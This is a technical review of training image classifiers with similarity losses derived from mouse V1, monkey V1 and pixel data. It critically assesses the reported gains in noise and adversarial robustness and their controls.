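### The predictive model

To get cleaner targets for the photographs without repeats, Li and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to predict each neuron's response from the picture. It has three convolutional layers with skip connections and a linear output for each neuron. It also takes in the mouse's pupil position, pupil size and running speed, to separate the effects of eye and body movements from those of the picture. Li and colleagues multiplied each neuron's predicted response by its reliability weight and by the correlation between its predicted and recorded responses, so neurons that the model predicted badly counted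 for little.

On the 100 repeated photographs, similarities computed from the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with the averaged recordings, compared with 0.39 for single trials. They also covered a wider range of values, which makes them easier to use as targets. The final training target was a table of similarities between the other 5,000 photographs, averaged over the eight scans. Its roughly 12.5 million pairs are far from independent. In the appendix to the later paper, 204 components were enough to explain more than 90% of the variance in such a table.

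The target is therefore the output of a small convolutional network fitted to mouse data, so some of its structure may come from the network rather than the mouse. Strongly regularised convolutional layers tend to produce smooth responses even when the data are poor, which matters when comparing the modelled target with the raw recordings.

### The similarity loss

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10 pictures with two losses at once:

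$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{similarity}}$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classification, and α sets the strength of the second. For a pair of pictures *i* and *j*, the second term is

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \Big[\operatorname{arctanh}\big(S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij}\big) - \operatorname{arctanh}\big(S^{\text{neural}}_{ij}\big)\Big]^2$$

Here S^neural is the target from the predictive model, and S^CNN is the same kind of cosine similarity computed from the network's own features. The function arctanh maps the interval from −1 to 1 onto the whole number line, and statisticians also use it to make correlation coefficients follow a nearly normal distribution.

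Suppose the network's similarity for two photographs is 0.6 and the target is 0.2. The penalty is the squared difference between their arctanh values, (0.693 − 0.203)² ≈ 0.24. If the network's similarity were 0.95 and the target 0.55, the gap would still be 0.4, but the penalty would be about 1.47. The same gap therefore adds much more to the loss when the network's similarity is close to 1.

With α = 20, the value used in the main experiments, the similarity term would add about 4.8 to the total loss if every pair in a batch had the mismatch of the first example. A network guessing evenly among ten classes has a cross-entropy of about 2.3, so the regulariser strongly influences early training.

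Each training step used a batch of CIFAR-10 pictures for the first loss and a batch of pairs of the mouse photographs for the second, and both losses adjusted the same convolutional filters. The network never received a neural target for a CIFAR-10 picture, so any benefit on CIFAR-10 must come from filters that carry over from the mouse photographs. The extra batch roughly doubled the training time, to about 4.5 hours on one graphics card. The finished network needs no neural data and runs like any other ResNet-18.

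### Which layer the training picks

V1 responds to simple features such as oriented edges, but Li and colleagues saw no principled way to decide in advance which layer of a ResNet corresponds to it. They computed similarities at five layers (1, 5, 9, 13 and 17) and combined them:

$$S^{\text{CNN}}_{ij} = \sum_k \gamma_k\, S^{\text{CNN-}k}_{ij}$$

The weights γ are positive, add up to one and change during training. Each starts at 0.2, and in most runs one weight ended near 1 and the rest near 0. The layer whose weight ended near 1 was typically layer 5, the last in the first group of blocks.

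The selected layer varied with the strength of the regulariser and from run to run. With α = 2 or 4, training selected layer 5 in every run. With α = 8, it selected layer 5 in a third of the runs and layer 9 in the rest, and with α = 16 it selected layer 5 in two thirds and layer 9 in the rest. With α = 32, it selected layer 1 in half the runs and layer 5 in the other half. There were only two or three runs at each strength, so the exact shares mean little, but training never selected layer 13 or 17. It seems to settle on whichever layer is easiest to match to the target, and the regulariser leaves the later layers free for classification.

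### Accuracy in random noise

The first test added Gaussian noise to the pictures, up to a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 grey levels. At the highest noise level, the ordinary ResNet-18 classified about 20% of pictures correctly and the network trained on mouse similarities about 50%, though the latter was slightly less accurate on clean pictures. Accuracy in noise rose steadily with α, but at α = 2 the network was almost indistinguishable from an ordinary one. The same pattern appeared with a larger ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes.

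Li and colleagues compared the mouse target with three others:

- **Shuffled similarities.** The numbers come from the mouse target, but they no longer belong to the right pairs of pictures.
- **VGG features.** The similarities come from a layer of VGG19, an older convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Earlier work had found this layer to be the most similar to V1.
- **Raw recordings.** The similarities come directly from the recorded responses, without the predictive model.

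All three improved accuracy in noise compared with no regulariser, but less than the modelled mouse target did. The raw recordings did not give the same boost, which Li and colleagues attribute to trial-to-trial variability. That is plausible because single-trial similarities are so unreliable. But the predictive model also adds the built-in preferences of a convolutional network, which might help even without information from the mouse. A predictive model trained on responses assigned to the wrong pictures would separate the two explanations, but the paper does not include this control.

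### Resistance to adversarial attacks

Li and colleagues also measured the median minimal perturbation over 1,000 test pictures. They used PGD for the L∞ norm and a gradient-based version of the Boundary Attack for L2. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version. It starts from a picture that the network puts in a different class and searches along the line to the original until it reaches the decision boundary. It then moves along the boundary towards the original, using the gradient to estimate the boundary's direction at each step.

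| Training target | Median L∞ perturbation | Gain | Median L2 perturbation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | – | 0.09 | – |
| Shuffled similarities | 0.0030 | 20% | 0.11 | 22% |
| VGG features | 0.0028 | 12% | 0.11 | 22% |
| Mouse V1 (modelled) | 0.0034 | 36% | 0.13 | 44% |

The mouse target gave the largest gain in both norms, but the shuffled control produced 0.0005 of the 0.0009 gain in L∞ and 0.02 of the 0.04 gain in L2. So about half the improvement did not depend on which pictures the mouse brain treats as similar. The remaining gain in L∞ is 0.0004, or about a tenth of a grey level. Li and colleagues show the spread over five training runs for the noise tests but report the attack results as single medians, so it is hard to judge how stable such a small difference is. They did not attack the network trained on raw recordings.

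Shuffled similarities can help because a network can predict random targets only by memorising them. If it doesn't memorise them, the easiest way to reduce its error is to give every pair of pictures about the same similarity, close to the average target. This stops the early layers from mapping many different pictures to nearly the same pattern. The constraint requires no brain data, and the success of pixel similarities, covered in the next section, also suggests that much of the benefit is generic.

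The L2 figures may be too high. A perturbation of *n* values has an L2 length of at most √n times its L∞ size. A grey CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so PGD's median of 0.0025 on the ordinary network implies a median L2 length of at most 0.08, but the figure from the L2 attack is 0.09. Every row of the table has the same mismatch. Either the networks took each grey picture as three identical colour channels, which the attacks could change separately, or the L2 attack missed shorter perturbations that PGD found.

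### Could masked gradients explain the gain?

Both attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could have inflated these figures. Li and colleagues addressed this in a supplement with seven attacks in four norms: L2, L∞, L1 (the sum of the absolute changes) and L0 (the number of changed values). They ran each attack five times at every setting and kept the smallest perturbation for each picture.

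They wrote that robustness clearly increased in L1, L2 and L∞, but that L0 attacks worked equally well on all the networks. They argued that masked gradients were therefore unlikely, since masking would presumably have hindered the L0 attacks too. But the figure caption lists L0, L1 and L∞ as the norms in which robustness increased, which would undermine this argument. The caption is probably wrong, because the main experiment found a gain in L2.

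The argument is weak even with the text's version. An L0 attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes, so it can move far from the original image. Gradients could be misleading near the original, where PGD searches, and still be informative farther away. Carlini and colleagues recommend more direct checks, including gradient-free attacks and perturbations transferred from a similar network.

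Defensive distillation, an earlier training method, shows why such checks are useful. It seemed to protect networks because it cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from almost 100% to 0.5%. But Brendel and colleagues still found small perturbations with the original Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the median perturbation was about 1.5 times as long for the distilled network as for the ordinary one. They called the sizes "fairly similar" and concluded that distillation did not significantly increase robustness. By that standard, the 1.4-fold gain from the mouse target is also small.

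Attias and colleagues later ran some of the missing checks on the mouse-regularised network, after retraining the predictive models with the code and data that Li and colleagues had released. The resulting networks were more robust than ordinary ones to noise, to FGSM perturbations transferred from an ordinary network, and to the Boundary Attack, but not to SimBA. The Boundary Attack uses only predicted labels, so the gain against it is evidence against gradient masking, although 50 steps are too few for the attack to converge. The failure against SimBA may fit the L0 result, because the pixel version of SimBA changes a limited number of pixels by a fixed amount, and the regulariser may do little against such sparse changes.

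Masking is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The regularised network is an ordinary ResNet-18 at test time, with no random or non-differentiable steps, and gradient attacks fool it with changes of less than one grey level. PGD alone may still have overstated some distances. Brendel and colleagues found in 2019 that an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 51.0% of pictures correctly under PGD but only 37.0% under their boundary-following attack at the same budget. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was nearly the same under the two attacks, at 57.1% and 57.0%.

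### The larger gain reported in 2023

Four years later, the same group reported a much larger effect. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, again measured minimal L∞ perturbations for an ordinary and a mouse-regularised ResNet-18 on grey CIFAR-10. With regularisation, the mean rose from 1.34/255 to 3.09/255. The median, the budget at which the attack succeeded on half the pictures, more than doubled, from 1.25/255 to 2.89/255. In 2019, the median had risen by about a third, from about 0.64/255 to 0.87/255.

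The two sets of figures are not comparable, mainly because the attacks had different goals. The 2019 attacks succeeded if the network chose any wrong class. The 2023 attacks were targeted, meaning that the researchers picked a wrong class at random for each picture in advance and the perturbation had to produce that class. An untargeted attack can use whichever of the nine wrong classes needs the smallest perturbation, so a targeted perturbation can never be smaller than the smallest possible untargeted one, and it may have to be much larger.

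The size of the difference depends on the network. Brendel and colleagues ran both types of attack on the same six networks in 2019. Switching from untargeted to targeted attacks raised the median L2 perturbation from 0.72 to 1.16 for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, and from 0.13 to 0.40 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The 2023 figures therefore can't be converted to untargeted ones with a fixed factor. A regulariser could also produce a large gain against targeted attacks but a small one against untargeted attacks, if it pushed most of the nine boundaries far away and moved the nearest one only slightly.

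The ordinary network has no neural target, so a change in that target cannot explain why its median roughly doubled between the two papers, from 0.64 to 1.25 grey levels. The change of attack is the most likely reason. The regularised network's median more than tripled, from 0.87 to 2.89. Targeting may have a larger effect on that network, or the neural target itself may have changed.

The training target may have changed between the two papers, because Li and colleagues improved their predictive model after submitting the 2019 paper. The new version gave even more weight to the most reliable neurons, which should make the similarities less noisy. They used it for the 2019 paper's supplementary tests but not for its main results. The 2023 paper cites the earlier one for training details and does not specify which version it used. If it used the new one, some of the extra gain may come from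 a better training target. An untargeted attack on the 2023 networks, or a targeted one on the 2019 networks, would show how much.

The 2023 comparison also has no shuffled control, so we cannot calculate how much of the larger gain depends on the content of the mouse data. If shuffled similarities still produced half of that gain, the mouse-specific part would be about 0.8 grey levels, but nobody has reported that measurement.

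Even the larger figure offers little protection at the standard budget of 8/255. The minimal perturbations of the regularised network had a mean of 3.09 grey levels and a standard deviation of 1.61, so a budget of 8 lies about three standard deviations above the mean. In any distribution, at most about 10% of values can lie that far above the mean. Robust accuracy at 8/255 against targeted attacks was therefore no more than about 10%, and untargeted attacks can only lower it. In the appendix to the same paper, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks had means of 15 to 18 grey levels. A later section discusses this gap.

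## Pixel similarity in place of neural recordings

Shuffled similarities, which carry no information about how the mouse responds to particular pictures, gave about half of the robustness that Li and colleagues gained from mouse V1. Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid kept the ResNet and the similarity loss, which penalises a network when its similarity for two pictures differs from a target, but they computed the targets from the pictures themselves instead of from mouse recordings. They first posted the paper in October 2024 as *A Brain-Inspired Regularizer for Adversarial Robustness*, and later revised and retitled it.

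The pixel similarity of two pictures is the cosine similarity of their pixel values after subtracting the mean. It is much like the neural similarity of Li and colleagues, but uses pixels instead of neurons. Two pictures have a high similarity if their light and dark areas fall in the same places, whatever the pictures show. A white plate on a dark table can be highly similar to a white cat on a dark sofa, while two photographs of the same cat in opposite corners of the frame may have a similarity around zero.

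### The overlap between mouse V1 and pixels

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) compared neural and pixel similarity in a short conference abstract, *Pixel-Based Similarities as Alternative to Neural Data in CNN Regularization*. They trained several models to predict the mouse responses in six scans and averaged the resulting similarities, which correlated with pixel similarity at r = 0.83. They say this may not be surprising, since V1 is the first visual area of the cortex.

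The correlation of 0.83 means that a linear relation to pixel similarity accounts for about 69% of the variance in the V1 target (0.83² ≈ 0.69). The rest could reflect V1's processing, but it could also be noise from the recordings or a by-product of the convolutional network that predicts the responses.

The correlation describes the predictive model, not the mouse. On the 100 photographs that the mice saw repeatedly, the model's similarities had a correlation of only 0.73 with the averaged recordings. If two quantities have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their correlation with each other must lie in the range

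$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Correlations of 0.83 and 0.73 are consistent with a correlation between pixel similarity and the recordings of anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.99, so pixel similarity may track the recordings closely or only loosely. The two figures also come from different sets of picture pairs, so even this range may not hold.

Li and colleagues suggested treating the shuffled target as the output of a badly trained predictive model. On that view, the advantage of the real target over the shuffled one showed the importance of a well-trained model. The overlap with pixels allows a less interesting explanation, which is that a good model of V1 recovers much of the structure already in the pixels, and shuffling destroys it.

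### Plain pixel similarity and its partial success

Attias and colleagues first used the raw pixel similarities as targets. The regularised network became more robust to Gaussian noise and to the Boundary Attack, but not to FGSM perturbations transferred from an unregularised network.

A linear score suggests why these tests can disagree. Suppose the network's score has weights w. Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ typically shifts the score by σ‖w‖₂. A transferred FGSM perturbation is ε times the sign of some other network's weights v, and it shifts the score by

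$$\varepsilon \sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v_i) = \varepsilon \sqrt{n}\;\|w\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where n is the number of pixels and θ is the angle between w and sign(v). For a grey CIFAR-10 picture, √n is 32. If cos θ is 0.3, the transferred perturbation shifts the score almost ten times as far as noise of the same size per pixel.

If a regulariser halves ‖w‖₂ without changing the direction of w, the distance to the decision boundary doubles and the effect of noise halves, so both of those tests show a clear gain. But the transferred perturbation still shifts the score nearly five times as far as noise did in the original network, which may be enough to fool the regularised network on most pictures. To resist transfer, the network also has to rely on different patterns from the substitute, which lowers cos θ. Plain pixel similarity probably made the network less sensitive overall without much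 changing which patterns it used.

This is an inference from a linear model, and the tests may also partly explain why plain pixel similarity succeeded. After only 50 steps, the Boundary Attack's images may still be close to the random noise it starts from, so the two successes may not be fully independent.

### The thresholded target

The version that worked against all three tests rounds each pixel similarity to one of three values:

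$$S^{Th}_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} > Th \\ -1 & \text{if } S^{\text{pixel}}_{ij} < -Th \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold Th is usually 0.8, and the weight of the similarity loss, α, is usually 10. The loss takes the arctanh of the target, which is infinite at 1 and −1, so Attias and colleagues move those two values slightly towards zero.

Take three pairs of pictures with pixel similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1, and suppose that the network's own similarities happen to equal the pixel similarities. With plain pixel targets, the loss would be zero for all three pairs. The thresholded targets give the following penalties, with 0.999 standing in for 1:

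| Pixel similarity | Thresholded target | Penalty | Penalty × α (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 5.4 | 54 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The penalty pushes the first pair strongly towards identical representations, though its size depends on the stand-in: a value of 0.9999 would make it 12.1 instead of 5.4. It pushes the second pair moderately towards unrelated representations, although the two pictures have a good deal in common. The third pair's representations are already nearly unrelated.

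Two random photographs seldom have a pixel similarity above 0.8 or below −0.8, so almost all pairs resemble the second and third rows. Training uses 16 pairs per step. Even if one pair in a hundred passed the threshold, about 85% of steps would contain none, and in those steps the loss would only push pictures apart.

The rare similar pairs could still matter, because they train the network's response to small changes. If a picture's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, a copy with an adversarial perturbation of 8/255 has a pixel similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, and a copy with Gaussian noise of 0.08 has about 0.95. The plain rule would give the noisy copy a target of 0.95, so the representation could change about as much as the pixels do, while the thresholded rule would give it a target of 1, so the representation should not change at all. Training never applies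 either rule to such copies, so any benefit has to generalise from pairs of different photographs.

### Networks, datasets and layers

Attias and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on greyscale images from CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (items of clothing), and a ResNet-34 on greyscale CIFAR-100. The images for the similarity loss came from the same dataset or another one, including ImageNet, for ten dataset pairings in all. Most results are averages over seven training runs with different random seeds.

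They chose α and the threshold separately for each pairing, and accepted only settings that kept clean accuracy at 90% or more of the ordinary network's. All six CIFAR pairings used α = 10 and a threshold of 0.8. For digits regularised with digits, α was 4 and the threshold was 0.2, so even loosely overlapping digits counted as the same picture. They did not search widely and think stronger settings probably exist.

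As in the mouse experiments, training selects which layer has to match the target. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet or CIFAR-100 images in the similarity loss, layer 1 had an average weight of 0.62 and layer 5 had 0.38. With CIFAR-10 images, the weight moved to layer 5 (0.56) and layer 9 (0.38). The ResNet-34 put 0.8 or more on its first layer when the images came from ImageNet or CIFAR-100. The last candidate layer got no weight in any of the ten pairings. Many of the averages are multiples of 1/8 or 1/7, which suggests that a typical run put all its weight on a single layer.

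The regulariser therefore acts early in the network, often on the output of the first convolution. This fits a target built from pixels, which is easiest to match in layers near the input. With the mouse target, layer 5 was selected most often.

To test whether the zeros or the ones in the thresholded target matter, Attias and colleagues trained some networks only on pairs with a target of 0 and others only on pairs with a target of 1 or −1. Other versions left out just the strongly positive pairs, just the strongly negative pairs, or the pairs of intermediate similarity. They plotted the results in an appendix, without stating there which range matters most. The important comparison is between the zero-only version and the full target. If zeros alone gave the full gain, the regulariser would be a penalty on similarity between pictures, and the pixels would serve only to exclude a few pairs.

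### Results and the match with the neural regulariser

With thresholded targets, the networks became more robust to Gaussian, uniform and salt-and-pepper noise. Attias and colleagues report that accuracy on clean pictures did not fall on MNIST and fell slightly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robustness to transferred FGSM attacks and to the Boundary Attack also rose across the dataset pairings. The method also worked on colour versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which the mouse experiments could not test because the mice saw only grey photographs.

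The attack strengths in each test were chosen to be high enough for the unregularised network to do badly. This makes differences between networks easy to see, but the results are hard to compare with those at standard attack strengths.

The Boundary Attack score also makes gains look larger. It is the median, over 1,000 test pictures, of the squared L2 length of the perturbation divided by the number of pixels. Squaring would turn the 44% gain in median L2 perturbation that Li and colleagues reported into a roughly 2.1-fold increase. Attias and colleagues averaged the score over five repeats of the attack. Keeping the smallest perturbation for each picture, as Li and colleagues did in their supplementary tests, would have given a tighter bound.

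The tests on common corruptions used a greyscale version of CIFAR-10-C. The regularised ResNet-18 had higher average accuracy than the ordinary one, with the largest gains on Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which consist mainly of fine detail. The separate noise tests had already shown a similar effect, so these gains are less of an independent confirmation than they seem. The regulariser gave no improvement on some of the other corruptions.

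In Attias and colleagues' main result, their regulariser improved robustness to noise, transferred FGSM and the Boundary Attack about as much as the retrained mouse regulariser did. This result is for the thresholded target, tuned for each pairing. The unthresholded target failed on transferred FGSM, where the mouse target succeeded. The modelled V1 responses therefore contain something useful that raw pixel similarities lack, although crude rounding compensates for the difference.

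### Cost

The similarity loss adds two forward passes per pair of pictures, so the default of 16 pairs adds 32 pictures to each classification batch of 64. The method also worked with 4, 8 and 32 pairs, and 4 pairs add only an eighth to the number of pictures processed. On one high-end graphics card, training took about 34 minutes for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 48 minutes for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. By comparison, adversarial training with seven PGD steps multiplies the computation by about eight.

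The default set of 5,000 pictures gives about 12.5 million pairs, but training uses only about 4% of them. Forty epochs of CIFAR-10 in batches of 64 take about 31,000 steps, which use roughly half a million pairs. This makes it less surprising that 1,000 pictures, or even 100, also improved robustness. A hundred pictures make only 4,950 pairs, so the network would see each pair about a hundred times. The improvement with so few pictures also suggests that the network learns something simple and general from the regulariser, since a table of 4,950 similarities can't hold much detail about natural images.

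### Attacks and benchmarks without a gain

Neither the pixel regulariser nor the mouse regulariser improved robustness to SimBA. This is a serious limitation, because SimBA needs few queries and is the kind of black-box attack that Attias and colleagues regard as realistic. Guo and colleagues tested it on an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on colour CIFAR-10. For every picture, it made the network predict a randomly chosen wrong class, using 322 queries on average.

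The size of SimBA's perturbations may explain the failure. Their average L2 length in that test was 2.04, or about nine grey levels per value if spread evenly. The mouse regulariser raised the median L2 distance to the nearest error by only 0.04, from 0.09 to 0.13, which would make little difference to an attack that moves so much farther than it needs to. This comparison is rough, because the networks and images differ and SimBA was targeting a particular class.

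Attias and colleagues compared their method on common corruptions with networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. They used the colour network that had done best on CIFAR-10-C and tested it at the highest severity. It did better than the leaderboard's ordinary network but worse than all three of its robust ones. Two of those had been adversarially trained, one against L∞ perturbations and the other against L2, and the third had been trained specifically for common corruptions. Choosing the best colour network favoured the pixel regulariser, so its shortfall against the robust networks is fairly clear. Attias and colleagues concede that their method doesn't perform as well as the best defences, and say they aimed to match the neural regulariser without neural data.

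*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute to AI safety, argues that most papers on neural regularisers compare regularised networks with ordinary ones, when the more relevant comparison is with robust networks.

The most important omission is white-box testing. Attias and colleagues report no results for AutoAttack or for PGD on the regularised network's own gradients, and transferred FGSM and a 50-step Boundary Attack cannot replace these tests.

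With the mouse regulariser, the median minimal perturbation under PGD was 0.87 grey levels. If the pixel regulariser is equivalent to it, its median should be about the same, and its robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255 is probably close to zero. This would be easy to check, since the code is public and the networks are small.

### Implications for V1 and for later brain areas

The substitution weakens the claim that robustness came from imitating mouse vision. If V1 similarities were special, a regulariser based only on pixel similarities should have done worse. Earlier results with a different neural regulariser had raised a similar doubt. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs*, Pirlot (2022) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with an added loss that rewards correlation between its responses and V1 recordings. Accuracy rose from 47.4% to 52.6%, but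 it also reached 52.3% with shuffled labels on the recordings, and with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. Under weak adversarial attacks the real recordings gave the most robust network, but under stronger ones the random numbers did.

These results don't rule out a contribution from V1. Two targets can produce equal gains for different reasons, and tests this weak could miss a real difference. Some of the gap between V1 similarities and pixel similarities may also be irrelevant to vision. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four model neurons that respond to directions around a circle. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ loses no information about the stimulus, yet the similarity between two stimuli 90 degrees apart is sin φ cos φ, which ranges from 0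 to 0.5. So two codes can be equally good for every task that treats all directions alike and still have different similarity tables. A network that copies the mouse's table may be copying some accidents of how the mouse's neurons are arranged.

No one seems to have independently replicated the pixel result yet, but others have also tried doing without neural recordings. In *Perceptual Regularization from Human Visual System Models Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Bansal and Kancharla use a computational model of the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between the eye and the cortex, to shape a network's gradients during training.

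The pixel result can't be assumed to hold for later brain areas, because the overlap with pixels exists only because V1 is so near the start of visual processing. Neurons in IT respond to objects even when their position or size changes somewhat, so two photographs of the same cat in opposite corners can produce similar activity there despite having almost unrelated pixels. An IT target would pull the network's representations of those photographs together, whereas thresholded pixel similarity would push them apart.

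A simulation in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that a similarity loss can transfer more than pixel structure if the target comes from a robust system. An adversarially trained network stood in for the brain, and a second network learned to match its similarities on clean examples only. The task was MNIST-1D, a synthetic set of short one-dimensional signals. With the smallest training set and an L∞ budget of 0.16, robust accuracy was 45% with ordinary training, 62% with similarity matching and 68% with adversarial training. Shuffled targets also improve robustness, so part of the 17-point gain may be generic. On CIFAR-10, the gain shrank and eventually disappeared as noise in the first network's activity increased, which is a problem for any target that comes from real neurons.

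## Monkey and human brain data as training targets

Pixel similarities can replace mouse V1 data partly because V1 is an early stage of visual processing. Other groups have used brains more like ours and areas later in the visual pathway, taking their targets from macaque V1, macaque IT and seven areas of the human brain. Their tests also differ, since the macaque V1 paper has no adversarial attack, the IT paper uses a very small perturbation budget, and the human paper includes AutoAttack but reports accuracy in a way that leaves out any loss on clean images.

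### Predicting the responses of monkey V1

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, trained a single network to classify pictures and to predict how V1 neurons respond to them. They recorded 458 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys looked at a central spot while greyscale ImageNet photographs appeared for 120 milliseconds each, and the researchers counted each neuron's spikes from 40 to 160 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. They used 24,000 photographs for training and another 75 for testing, each of the 75 shown 40 to 50 times per session.

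The network was a VGG-19 trained to classify images from a greyscale version of Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. The prediction branch split off after the fifth convolutional layer, which earlier work had found best for predicting V1, so the two tasks shared only the layers up to that point.

Safarani and colleagues first fitted a separate predictive model to the recordings, as in the mouse experiments. They used it to generate responses to all the Tiny ImageNet pictures, so every picture in the classification task had its own neural target, free of trial-to-trial noise. The CIFAR-10 pictures in the mouse experiments had no neural targets.

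Li and colleagues set the balance between their two losses by hand. Safarani and colleagues let training find it:

$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2} L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2} L_{\text{MSE}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n$$

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss for classification, and L_MSE is the mean squared error of the predicted responses. Training adjusts σ_c and σ_n along with the network's weights. Raising either one shrinks its task's term but increases the logarithm. For any given L_MSE, the best σ_n² equals L_MSE, which makes the weighted term ½. The classification term is also ½ at the best σ_c. Both tasks therefore keep a similar influence on the shared layers, and cutting either loss by a tenth lowers the total loss by the same amount, whatever its units.

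### Can this method transfer robustness at all?

Safarani and colleagues tested this with an artificial brain, a network called the "oracle" whose robustness they controlled. They trained it on an equal mix of clean and distorted pictures, with an extra loss that encouraged the fifth layer to respond similarly to differently distorted copies of the same picture. They then froze the layers up to the fifth and retrained the rest on clean pictures, so that any special robustness had to come from the early layers.

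Next they used the oracle to generate V1-like responses to clean pictures, and trained a new network to predict those responses while classifying. The new network was never trained on distorted pictures, but in most cases it was nearly as robust as the oracle. So training on responses to clean pictures can transfer robustness from one network to another, at least when the source network is robust and its responses contain no noise.

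### Results with the monkey targets

The test used 14 types of common corruption at five levels of severity. For each type, Safarani and colleagues divided a network's accuracy by the ordinary network's accuracy, then averaged the 14 ratios to get its score. If the ordinary network classified 20% of the corrupted pictures correctly, a score of 118% would correspond to about 24%.

| Training target | Accuracy on clean pictures | Corruption score |
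|---|---|---|
| None | 49.3% | 100% |
| Recorded V1 responses | – | 109% |
| Modelled V1 responses | 46.3% | 118% |
| Modelled responses, shuffled across pictures | 44.7% | 98% |

The modelled V1 responses improved accuracy on nine of the 14 corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital distortions, but not on weather effects such as fog and snow. The modelled responses also worked better than the actual recordings. Safarani and colleagues suggest this is because the model removes noise and supplies targets for the same 100,000 pictures that the network has to classify.

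Close to a third of the gain does not depend on the content of the V1 data, if each network's accuracy on corrupted pictures is divided by its own accuracy on clean ones. The shuffled network kept about 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy on corrupted pictures but only 91% of its clean accuracy, so its adjusted score would be roughly 108%, compared with 126% for the network trained on the real data. Without this adjustment, the whole gain seems to depend on the content of the V1 data, because the corruption score also reflects clean accuracy, which fell most in the shuffled network. The human experiments below use a measure that adjusts for clean accuracy.

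Safarani and colleagues also varied the proportion of neural data in training, with five runs at each of 12 settings. Networks that predicted V1 better were more robust, even after controlling for clean accuracy in a regression. The coefficient for V1 prediction was 54.72 with real responses and 0.26 with shuffled ones.

To see what the fifth layer had learned, the researchers took a noisy picture and searched for a second picture that produced the same activity in that layer, with a limit on the second picture's total contrast. Under a tight limit, the search has to use that contrast on the patterns to which the layer is most sensitive. In a simple approximation, the second picture keeps a fraction λ/(λ + γ) of each pattern, where λ is the layer's sensitivity to the pattern and γ grows as the limit gets tighter. With γ = 1, it keeps 90% of a pattern with λ = 9 and only 9% of a pattern with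 λ = 0.1.

Pictures rebuilt from the ordinary network kept more background noise, while those from the V1-trained network had stronger edges and object boundaries. In 70 clean photographs, the V1-trained network also put more contrast where a model of human gaze predicted people would look. Safarani and colleagues stress that this is only correlated with robustness. It could be a cause of the robustness or a side effect of training on V1.

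### The adversarial test of the monkey-trained network

Safarani and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their results can't show whether training with monkey V1 data helps against deliberately chosen perturbations. Li and colleagues tested this in 2023 by attacking a VGG-19 trained with the monkey data on grey Tiny ImageNet, using the same targeted, gradient-based boundary attack as on the mouse-regularised network.

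The mean minimal L∞ perturbation rose from 1.93/255 for the ordinary VGG-19 to 2.64/255 for the monkey-regularised one (37%). The budget at which the attack succeeded on half the pictures rose from 1.84/255 to 2.46/255 (34%). The mouse regulariser had more than doubled both figures for a ResNet-18, but this doesn't show that mouse V1 is the better target, because the networks, pictures and losses all differ.

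At the standard budget of 8/255, the monkey-regularised network has almost no protection. Its minimal perturbations had a standard deviation of 1.26 grey levels, so a budget of 8 is more than four standard deviations above their mean. By the same reasoning as for the mouse network, its robust accuracy is at most about 5%, and probably much lower because the attack was targeted.

As with the mouse network, Li and colleagues ran no shuffled control, so we can't tell how much of the extra 0.7 grey levels depends on what V1 neurons respond to. Shuffled targets barely improved robustness in the monkey corruption tests, but they raised adversarial robustness in the mouse experiments.

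Regularising with the monkey data also changed the network's use of spatial frequency only slightly. Half the power of the perturbations against the ordinary VGG-19 lay below 0.316 of the sampling frequency, compared with 0.306 for the monkey-regularised network, and this difference was smaller than the spread between pictures. Li and colleagues also tested hybrid pictures, which combine the coarse detail of one photograph with the fine detail of another. The frequency at which the network switched from one photograph's class to the other's fell from 0.426 to 0.376, a smaller shift than with the mouse data. A preference for coarse detail, which the next section examines, therefore explains the monkey result less convincingly than the mouse result.

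Safarani and colleagues had reached a similar view from their rebuilt pictures. They adjusted the strength of each frequency in the noisy original to match the rebuilt version. If the network had only learned to favour certain frequencies, the two pictures should have looked the same, but the adjusted original had more background noise and weaker edges.

### Aligning a network with monkey IT

V1 may not be the best area to copy. According to *Monkey upload*, a later project that aligns several stages of a network with the macaque visual system, V1 responses are very sensitive to small changes in an image because V1 neurons detect only simple features. The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is a natural alternative because its activity predicts primates' object recognition very accurately.

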